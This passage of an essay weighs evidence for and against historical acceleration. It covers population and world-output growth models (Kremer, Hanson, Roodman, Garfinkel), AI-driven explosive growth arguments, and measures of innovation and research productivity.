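growth rate of population = gN / (1 − α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population, as in the 1960 equation with k equal to one. The same curve results whether people form coalitions against nature or share inventions such as the plough, so a good fit can't show which explanation is right.

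The date depends heavily on the assumption about invention. If discoveries became harder as knowledge accumulated, the growth rate would rise less than in proportion to population, and the exponent k would be above one. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* finds that an exponent of 1.17, with a convergence date of around 2100, also fits the historical data reasonably well.

Kremer had a better test than curve-fitting. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another for about 10,000 years. They all began with roughly similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the largest regions, and by 1500 they should have supported more people per square kilometre than the smaller ones.

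Larger regions broadly had denser populations in 1500. By Kremer's figures, Eurasia and Africa together had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The estimates for Tasmania are too uncertain to show whether it was more or less densely populated than Australia. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, died out.

The comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia's advantage came largely from its many plants and animals suitable for farming, which a bigger population couldn't have invented. The American figure is also doubtful. Kremer used a population of 14 million, but some historians prefer 50 million or more. Fifty million would raise the density to about 1.3, still well below that of Eurasia and Africa, so the ranking wouldn't change. The comparison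 is decent evidence that large, connected populations accumulate more technology, but it doesn't show whether the exponent is exactly one.

The loop in the model failed in the twentieth century because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. People went on producing ideas, but they had smaller families and higher incomes. Kremer knew this and included a version in which population growth rises with income at first and then falls.

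### How far back the hyperbola goes

Most of the long population record is made up of educated guesses. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) notes that precise figures exist only from 1950. For earlier dates, historians estimate population from tax rolls, partial censuses, settlement remains and assumptions about how many people the land could feed. The table compares the 1960 equation's figures with the range of published estimates that the US Census Bureau has compiled.

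| Year | Equation (millions) | Published estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 16 | 1–10 |
| 1 CE | 95 | 170–400 |
| 1000 | 187 | 254–345 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425–540 |
| 1700 | 580 | 600–679 |
| 1800 | 833 | 813–1,125 |

Even allowing for the wide ranges in the population estimates, the equation doesn't fit them before about 1700. It predicts that the population grew about sixfold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, but the estimates imply at least a 17-fold increase. It predicts another sixfold increase between the year 1 and 1700, but the estimates allow fourfold at most. Population grew faster than the equation predicts after the invention of farming, and then much more slowly.

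This weakens one of the 1960 paper's more striking claims, that Charlemagne could have predicted the convergence date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A predicted date that stayed stable for over a thousand years would be strong evidence against a memory effect, because such an effect would make the date move with the observer. But the claim assumes the population figures available in 1960, and Charlemagne would have drawn a different curve using other estimates for antiquity.

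In newer fits, too, hyperbolic growth begins late. Victor Yakovenko, the physicist who organised the Vienna conference, fitted data from 10,000 BCE onward in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He found slow exponential growth at first, with the population doubling roughly every 2,100 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a convergence date of 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was linearly related to population from 1700 to 2000. The timing is suggestive, but the correlation doesn't show that fossil fuels caused the population growth, since more people also burn more fuel.

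Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues reach a similar starting date with a more sensitive test, plotting the inverse of the growth rate against time. In hyperbolic growth, this inverse is proportional to the time left before the convergence date, so it falls to zero in a straight line. They find such a line for about 290 years, pointing to 2026, and then a reversal that has lasted six decades. Before that, they find long stretches of exponential growth and a pause of more than 500 years in antiquity, when population stayed near 200 million. However, they derived their 206 data points by smoothing scattered estimates, so the early points aren't separate measurements, and growth rates calculated from them depend on the smoothing.

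If they are right, Kremer's simple loop didn't drive population growth for most of history. The loop predicts that growth rates rise whenever population does, so constant exponential growth over millennia shouldn't happen. Plagues and collapsing states could explain the pauses, but with so many exceptions before 1700, the loop mostly describes the past three centuries.

Extending the curves past the break has produced a new set of dates. Yakovenko keeps the denominator from reaching zero:

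N = C / √[(T − t)² + τ²].

Here C is a constant and τ sets the width of the peak. Far from T the curve is nearly the old hyperbola, but at T the population peaks and then declines as a mirror image of its rise. Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put the peak in 2026 at slightly more than eight billion. The 2025 version has T at 2030 and τ at 32 years. That curve gives average growth of about 0.5 per cent a year between 2022 and 2026, but the population grew from 8 billion to about 8.3 billion, closer to 0.9 per cent a year. A peak by 2030 now looks unlikely, and the United Nations expects one of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

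Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe all 12,000 years with one equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is population. A positive K leads to an explosion, and a negative K leads to growth slower than exponential. They find that K switched from 0.072 to −0.032 in about 1970, and that without the switch the explosion might have come as early as 2053. But they allow K to change whenever the pattern of growth changes, so the equation couldn't have predicted the switch. Their most alarming scenario, in which population halves by 2064, assumes that the Earth can support only two billion people and that this limit suddenly takes effect.

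### What more people do to the intervals

World population grew about sixfold between 1700 and 1974. If every person is equally likely to make an important invention, the intervals between inventions should have shrunk to about a sixth of their former length over that period, even with no increase in cleverness and no bias in memory.

An effect of this size can account for much of the recent part of the milestone lists. On Panov's list, the interval after the milestone of 1950 is about an eighth as long as the one after 1500, and population grew five- or sixfold between those dates. The comparison is rough, because Panov chose the milestones and nobody knows whether inventions per person stayed constant, but it makes a purely psychological explanation of the past five centuries hard to defend. Population growth does not explain the older part of his line, which stays straight through long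 periods when population grew exponentially or hardly at all.

Population growth became a weaker cause of acceleration after the 1960s. If population rises from 8.3 billion to the peak of 10.3 billion projected by the United Nations, that increase alone would shorten the intervals by only about another fifth, and they would lengthen once population fell. After that, inventions could keep coming faster only if each person produced more of them or machines did part of the inventing.

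## World output as one accelerating curve or separate phases

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing quickly, because people got richer as their families got smaller. So most serious attempts to extrapolate history now use gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019. Its first doubling after 10,000 BCE probably took about 6,000 years.

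Everyone in this debate accepts that world output grows far faster now than it did before the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about whether the growth rate rose along one steepening curve, through a few long phases of steady growth, or in a single jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as three successive modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals. The growth rate rises only when a faster mode takes over.

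| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The world economy has never sustained a doubling time of 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, it is still moving from the farming growth rate to the industrial one.

In the simplest version of the model, output is a sum of exponentials, one for each mode:

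Y(t) = A₁2^(t/D₁) + A₂2^(t/D₂) + A₃2^(t/D₃).

Here D is a mode's doubling time and A is its size at the start. Every mode exists from the beginning, but the fast ones start tiny. Suppose farming provides 1 per cent of output and hunting the rest. Farming catches up after about 6,000 years, while hunting grows by only 2 per cent. This change looks sudden compared with the two million years before it, though neither activity's growth rate changed.

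Hanson also fitted a version in which modes can replace or depend on one another. Farming mostly replaced hunting, but industry complemented farming, so the Industrial Revolution was a smoother change.

Hanson found that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. The figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) are consistent with this, implying that output grew about 200-fold between 5000 BCE and 1700, and another 185-fold by 2019. If a few hundred is the usual limit, a new mode could begin this century. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 9 to 16 days for the new mode.

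Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode, and two speed-ups are very little to extrapolate from. His forecast also changed a lot between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. A later model, which worked out the effects of machine intelligence instead of extending the past pattern, gave about 18 months.

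### Roodman's curve with random shocks

David Roodman wrote his paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He tested whether a single growth law could cover everything since 10,000 BCE:

growth rate = sYᴮ.

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as in the 1960 population equation. If B is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

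Roodman added a small depreciation term and random shocks. The shocks compound, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. He fitted the model to 36 dates and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance in the model that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Neither figure includes the chance that the model's equation is wrong.

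When Roodman (2020) started the simulations in 10,000 BCE instead, the median takeoff date was 1527 CE. One of the 20 simulated histories in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* takes off before 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. So in this model, chance can move the date by thousands of years. The range around the 2047 estimate is much narrower, mainly because those simulations start from an economy that is already huge.

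Roodman also checked how surprising each period was by fitting the model only to earlier data and simulating forward. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Every result since 1990 has been low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. He took these streaks of high and low results as evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his curve predicts.

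When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median projected date was 2031. Adding the slow growth of the next 19 years moved it to 2047. Without shocks, a curve that ends in 2047 needs growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and 8.7 per cent in 2026, but growth averaged about 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2019. Unless growth speeds up sharply, the date will keep moving later.

Roodman follows Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in treating a singularity in a model as a sign that the system is approaching a change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosive growth in his simulation turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable and might spike or plunge, with AI the most plausible cause of a spike.

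This is a reasonable way to read an impossible forecast, but it is much harder to test than a predicted date. Steady growth is also possible. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and Roodman admits that his model can't explain why.

### How the early figures were made

Nobody recorded world output in 3000 BCE, so Roodman multiplied an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. For income he used the economist Angus Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose with population. His seven output figures between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 therefore contain no information beyond the population estimates.

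This rule produces at least one doubtful result. Its estimate of world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because the Black Death reduced the population, but historians think the survivors became richer, at least in Europe.

Hanson relied on an older series by the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Income in DeLong's series rises from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while in Maddison's it falls from $467 to $453. DeLong also added a fourfold increase in output after 1800 to allow for better goods, but made no such allowance for earlier improvements, so the industrial jump looks larger.

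The population figures have the same weakness. Roodman took most of the early ones from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they hadn't pulled their figures "out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so estimates of economic growth based on their figures partly reflect that view. They also rounded heavily, and Roodman's table gives world population as exactly 190 million in the years 200, 400 and 500.

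Filling gaps between estimates can itself create a smooth curve. Suppose the only real estimates were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 168 million in the year 1. The table shows two ways of filling in the population between those dates.

| Year | Constant percentage growth (millions) | Hyperbolic growth (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4 |
| 5000 BCE | 26 | 8 |
| 2500 BCE | 66 | 15 |
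| 1 CE | 168 | 168 |

Anyone who later treated all four rows as data would find excellent support for exponential growth in one column and for hyperbolic growth in the other. The extra rows would make the fit look stronger without adding evidence.

Roodman gave less weight to old figures and tested how errors in them would affect the forecast. Lowering them all, with the oldest lowered most, moved the median date only to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. The forecast therefore depends little on the overall level of the ancient estimates. But he shifted them all in the same direction each time, which does little to test for errors in the shape of the curve between them.

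### One jump instead of a trend

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed this evidence and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

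The difference matters for forecasting. If the Industrial Revolution was part of a long-running acceleration, growth should keep speeding up, but if it was a one-off transition, an economy that has industrialised has no particular reason to speed up again.

Garfinkel fitted the growth law to population before 1700 and got an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but it also allows considerable acceleration. He adds that the data are too poor to settle the question.

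He also draws on economic history. Before industry, nearly everyone farmed, energy came mostly from plants and muscles, and organised research barely existed. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and the machines started a cycle of invention that spread abroad. A chain like this could produce a jump without any steady build-up over the previous ten thousand years.

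Better data from one country also suggest that growth started abruptly. *When Did Growth Begin* (2025) estimates that productivity in England didn't grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. However, the margin of error before 1600 is wide enough to include the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply.

DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, takes the idea of a single jump furthest. He identifies the singularity with the long nineteenth century and thinks people may never again see such profound change so fast.

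A related proposal also rejects exponential growth. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and that those amounts have changed only occasionally. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it doubles in 50 years, but the next doubling takes 100. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, report that this model outperforms the exponential one across countries and periods, and that professional forecasts also follow it. If they are right, each doubling of productivity in normal times takes longer than the last.

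### The replies

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals one, even though any B above zero leads to infinite output. He also complained that critics rarely specify what random errors they would accept, and that without specifying this, any curve can fit. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and thought it quite possible that those episodes are all in the past.

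He added that separate phases wouldn't necessarily rule out a singularity. If a mode of growth that doubles output within days gave way to one a hundred times faster, the next change could follow almost at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, tried to avoid the unreliable middle of the record by comparing its two halves. Output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's figures show that it grew only 49-fold, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization.

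That argument depends on the world's population in the year 1. If it was 400 million, the top of the published range, it had grown at least 40-fold in the previous 10,000 years, even from the highest estimate for 10,000 BCE. It then less than doubled by 1700. At that pace, it would grow at most about 22-fold in 10,000 years, so on those figures growth slowed. Christiano recognised that errors in this part of the record matter most.

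He also questioned the archaeological evidence for separate surges, which radiocarbon studies date to the start of intensive farming in each region. If researchers recognise intensive farming partly by the surge, the match follows from their method, a problem that also affects milestone lists.

His own forecast requires much less from the data. Growth has accelerated several times, so he thinks each doubling of output brings a fair chance of another acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, likewise calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The ancient figures can't support a much stronger claim, and although they leave another acceleration possible, we can't use them to predict when it would happen.

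### What each account does to the intervals

None of these accounts gives much support to milestone lists. The table shows how long output takes to double under each one and how far apart the major changes are.

| Account | Time for output to double | Major changes |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve | Each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last | No sharp breaks, only gradual acceleration |
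| Hanson's modes | Constant within a mode, then more than 100 times shorter | Two so far, after about 2 million years and then about 7,000 |
| One industrial jump | Roughly 800 years before 1500, about 20 years now | One, with no series to extend |

Only Roodman's curve makes intervals shrink steadily. On that curve, output would have to grow about 3.5-fold from one milestone to the next for each interval in an event list to be half as long as the one before. The model does not imply that important events should follow output in this way.

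Hanson's modes shorten much faster than Schmidhuber's intervals, since farming lasted about 1/300 as long as hunting. If a new mode began in 2050, industry would have lasted about a twentieth as long as farming. In Hanson's scheme, printing, steam engines and computers would be events within a mode or parts of the transition between two modes, rather than evenly spaced steps toward a convergence date.

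### Growth without more births

Roodman uses an example to show why economies can accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills would double output, and the doubling of technology doubles it again, to four. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

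The loop works only if output raises every important input, including labour. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that growth stopped accelerating because falling birth rates broke this loop, as they broke Kremer's loop.

This explains the lack of acceleration better than it explains the steady growth that followed. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Something else must have made up for the slower growth in the number of workers.

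AI could repair the loop by making workers something an economy can build. A standard equation for output is

Y = AKᵅL^(1−α),

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. If α is 0.3 and the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 23 per cent. If machines could do everything workers do, doubling them would double output, and the equation would become Y = AK. When a share s of output goes into new machines, capital then grows at the rate sA, ignoring wear and tear. With fixed technology that is ordinary exponential growth. But these machines could also do research, which would raise A, and growth would accelerate again.

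Raising and training a human researcher takes more than 20 years, while copying an AI system takes only hardware and power. A reviewer of the essay *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* likewise argues that AI systems can copy themselves and so remove the limit set by births. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which would double world output about every two and a half years.

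This argument is much stronger than extending a curve from 10,000 BCE, because it doesn't need the ancient data and would still work if Garfinkel were right about the past. It depends on whether AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research, and whether the machines can be built fast enough.

### Where the loop could stall

William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, focuses on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing can drive growth by itself; otherwise, the scarce inputs limit output however cheap computing becomes. His tests suggested that a singularity wasn't near, but they predate today's AI systems.

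Even a small share of work that AI cannot do can limit growth. If producing anything takes a fixed mix of tasks, and AI makes 90 per cent of them free and instant, people still have to do the other 10 per cent. Once everyone has moved into those tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of about 12 per cent a year. This would be faster than the world economy has ever grown, but well short of Davidson's threshold, and it would end unless AI took over the remaining tasks.

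Physical limits work in a similar way. An AI system can design a power station in an afternoon, but people or machines still have to build it, and new machines need energy, minerals and factories. Robots could eventually do the building, so these limits may only delay the loop. The length of the delay matters a lot, because forecast doubling times range from days to years.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. They judged most of these arguments unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

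The research on additive growth gives another reason for caution, because over the past century productivity rose by roughly constant amounts rather than accelerating, even though countries hired more researchers and bought much better computers. But people did that research, so the record doesn't show what automated research would do.

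## Whether inventions, research and AI progress still accelerate

In growth models, new ideas make output accelerate, but output figures don't measure ideas. Several researchers have tried to measure invention more directly, using chronologies with thousands of entries or yearly records of progress. If the intervals between major events are really shrinking, these denser records should show it. They also depend less on whether one author considers the Internet as important as the Industrial Revolution.

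### Inventions per person

The most disputed count is by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took the 7,198 entries since the end of the Dark Ages from Bunch and Hellemans's chronology of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The resulting rate peaks around 1845 in ten-year averages. A smooth curve fitted to the yearly figures peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century, although people had more schooling by then and had invented the computer.

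The curve is a bell adjusted for population:

r = 15.11 P^0.3078 × exp{−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²}.

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The bell curve is centred on 1832, but population growth makes it taller over time, which delays the peak to 1873. Multiplying r by P gives the total number of events per year.

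| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | 14 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

On this curve, inventions kept arriving faster until about 1980, more than a century after the rate per person peaked. The average wait between entries fell from 17 days in 1873 to nine days in 1980. If the entries had followed Schmidhuber's series, which converges in 2040, their rate would have risen 2.8-fold over that period, but on the curve it only doubled.

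The fall after 1980 is less certain because, as with Modis's peak, a bell curve has to fall at some point. Huebner also used the curve to estimate an economic limit to technology, and thought the world had reached 85 per cent of it by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. But the area under a bell curve is always finite, so this method would have produced a limit whether or not one exists.

Dividing the number of inventions by population measures how inventive the average person is rather than how fast inventions arrive. *Scientific stagnation*, an essay on diminishing returns to research, gives an example. World population grew about 3.75-fold during the twentieth century. If the number of scientists had grown only that much, and each had become half as productive, the world would still have produced almost twice as much science per year in 2000 as in 1900.

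The choice of denominator also affects how steep the decline looks. Huebner points out that dividing by world output per person instead of population would make inventions fall 2.55 times further over the twentieth century. He presents this as a sign that his estimate is cautious, but it also shows that dividing by something that grows quickly can easily produce a decline. The undivided count is a better starting point for judging whether history is speeding up.

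John Smart, a futurist who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied in the same journal that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. He may be right, since a phone contains thousands of improvements that no chronology lists separately. But if he is, acceleration is hard to test, because nobody can count overlooked inventions.

Other objections concerned particular technologies. A New Scientist report, reposted as Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), mentions rapid progress in genome sequencing and nanoscale machinery, and Internet capacity growing even faster than computer power. Huebner replied that advances had long been arriving later than predicted. Both can be true, because a few fields can advance quickly while the average slows.

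Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, summarised the issue as a decline in the share of the world's population that produces innovations. Such a decline doesn't require a limit on technology. In the twentieth century, population grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research.

To get around this problem, Huebner also divided the number of patents granted to US residents each year by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. US Patent and Trademark Office figures imply that by the mid-2010s it had passed the 1916 peak, with more than 400 patents per million residents a year. Patents therefore no longer seem to support the claim of a permanent decline. The recovery is only weak evidence of renewed acceleration, though, because patent law changed a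 lot over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Because of recency bias, chronologies include too many recent events, so the true decline per person would be steeper than the one Huebner found. He gives the example of space shuttle missions, which account for 37 events in the chronology between 1981 and 2003, most of them arguably small improvements on the first flight.

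Slow recognition has the opposite effect. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a discovery essential to the mRNA vaccines in 2005, but few people outside their field noticed it until 2020. A chronology published in 2004 must have missed some discoveries from the 1980s and 1990s for the same reason, so the true decline would be less steep than it shows.

The two biases don't simply cancel out, because they affect different periods. Slow recognition mainly affects the last few decades before publication. It can't easily explain why the rate per person was already falling in 1900–1950, because by 2004 historians had had at least half a century to recognise the inventions of that period. Recency bias could extend over centuries, depending on how quickly compilers lose interest in older events.

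If the 1/age rule applied in full, recency bias would have made an invention from 1980, which was 24 years old when the chronology appeared, 5.5 times as likely to get in as one from 1873, which was 131 years old. Correcting for this would mean that the world produced only about a third as many inventions per year in 1980 as in 1873, and a tenth as many per person. That is hard to believe, because the world of 1980 had three times as many people and far more scientists. Editors with room for thousands of entries probably forget much more slowly than the 1/age rule predicts.

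### Murray's inventory

In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), the political scientist Charles Murray tried to avoid judging recent events by covering only 800 BCE to 1950. He compiled inventories of people and events from many histories, chronologies and biographical dictionaries, and counted a person as significant if at least half the qualified sources for their field mentioned them. According to nomagicpill's *Analysis and review of Murray's Human Accomplishment*, 4,002 people passed this test, as did 1,560 of 8,759 scientific and technological events.

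Murray stopped at 1950 because he thought judgements about later work were little better than guesses. String theory, for example, might prove to be a great discovery, a partly correct idea or a major mistake. He argued that fifty years is a long time for a false scientific finding to survive. The Atlas Society adds that most of his sources appeared after 1970, so their authors had some hindsight.

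The early cutoff reduces recency bias but doesn't remove it, and Murray gives an example of how strong that bias can be. In 1899 the editor of London's *Daily Telegraph* chose the world's 100 best novels, by 61 authors. Only 27 of those authors qualify as significant in Murray's inventory, and 17 of the others don't appear in any of his 20 sources. People judged the same books twice in this case, about a century apart, whereas the milestone lists include no such repeat judgment.

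He also cites two scholars who measured how coverage falls with age in a news almanac from 1978. From their figures, he calculates that the years 1800–1850 get 35 per cent as much space as 1900–1950 simply because they are older. The scholars described the decline as exponential, but the 1/age rule gives almost the same result, 32 per cent, for a book published in 1978. Murray found the bias less extreme in histories of the arts and sciences than in general histories, which fits the doubts about applying 1/age to the Bunch and Hellemans chronology.

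Murray's results follow the same pattern as Huebner's. The number of significant people in the West rose rapidly from 1700 to 1950, but the number per head of population generally began to fall in the nineteenth century. Murray thinks the real decline was steeper, both because of the recency bias and because education gave a growing share of the population a realistic chance to use its talents. Most potential scientists in earlier societies of subsistence farmers never got that chance.

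According to the Adam Smith Institute, a 2012 study by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's and Murray's figures, so the nineteenth-century peak per person doesn't depend on one book. But both men used reference works from much the same era and divided by population, so they could share errors. Murray placed 97 per cent of scientific accomplishment in Europe and North America, and The Atlas Society's reviewer criticised him for using few non-Western sources. Better coverage of China, India and the Islamic world would probably add many early achievements and make the record less concentrated toward the present.

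Murray considers the decline per person in the sciences largely benign. In passages reproduced in broncobilli's *Human Accomplishment by Charles Murray* (2016), he cites the biologist Gunther Stent, who argued in 1969 that people can finish some subjects, such as anatomy. The physicist Richard Feynman compared his period of discovery to the discovery of America, which can happen only once.

Murray also distinguishes an advance's contribution to knowledge from its effect on daily life. The internal combustion engine transformed daily life but added no more to human understanding than many other advances of its time. He writes that the rate would have gone "through the roof" if his inventories had measured the effect on daily life. Milestone lists mix the two criteria, including the structure of DNA for its contribution to knowledge and the steam engine for its practical effects. An author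 can therefore find acceleration or decline in the same century, depending on which criterion gets more weight.

### More researchers for the same progress

Measurements made at the time avoid having to decide later which discoveries mattered. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared technical progress with the effort behind it. They define research productivity as

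research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

To estimate the effective number of researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace roughly held from the early 1970s to 2014, but sustaining it in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year. They also found declines in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

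The doublings in Moore's law, often cited as an example of accelerating technology, are evenly spaced, so they don't converge on a date. Even this steady pace depended on a rapidly growing workforce.

How far research productivity has fallen depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, which has declined. They treat every doubling as equal, whether it adds a few thousand transistors to a chip or a few billion. Counted in transistors, each researcher achieved over 100,000 times as much per year in 2014 as in 1971. That doesn't make their measure wrong, since a single transistor is worth far less than it used to be.

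*Scientific stagnation* quotes an older calculation by the economist Benjamin Jones that shows the same dependence on units. The number of US knowledge-producing workers rose about 19-fold during the twentieth century, while productivity rose about sixfold at a steady percentage rate. In absolute terms, each worker in 2000 added about 32 per cent (6/19) as much to productivity per year as a worker in 1900. In percentage terms, each added about 5 per cent (1/19) as much.

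Jones suggests that part of the decline comes from how much researchers have to learn before they can contribute anything new. He estimates that great minds typically began active research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. The age at which they were most likely to make a great discovery rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Physics was an exception during the quantum revolution, when researchers made discoveries at younger ages. This fits his explanation, because much of the older knowledge had suddenly become less useful.

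Even with these findings, discoveries can come faster if the number of researchers grows faster than their productivity falls. But the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever.

### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied what later researchers did with new work. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it was based on. If it builds on that earlier work, they should cite both. The score is

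CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where nᵢ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 for work that entirely consolidates what came before to 1 for work that entirely displaces it.

Park and colleagues scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness, using citations from the first five years after publication. In every broad field, the average score fell by more than 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 79 to 92 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. A steady number of breakthroughs per year would mean that the intervals between them stayed the same length.

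In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues blamed the decline on bad data. If a database records no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, so the paper gets a perfect score as soon as another paper cites it. The database had missed the references in many such papers, more often in older ones. They also reported that a fault in the plotting software had hidden these perfect scores from the original charts. When they removed the affected papers, the decline almost disappeared.

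Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many papers lacking references, and had judged the remaining trend by eye. They still found a statistically significant decline in disruptiveness when they used the critics' data and exclusions.

The missing references inflate old papers' scores. The reply makes it likely that some decline remains, but with millions of papers even a small decline would be statistically significant, so the original figure of more than 90 per cent is doubtful. Authors also list more references than they used to. This gives later papers more chances to cite one of those references, which pulls the earlier paper's score toward zero or below.

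### The strongest case for acceleration

In current data, acceleration is easiest to see in AI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026). A test like this is useful for only a short time, because scores can't go above 100 per cent.

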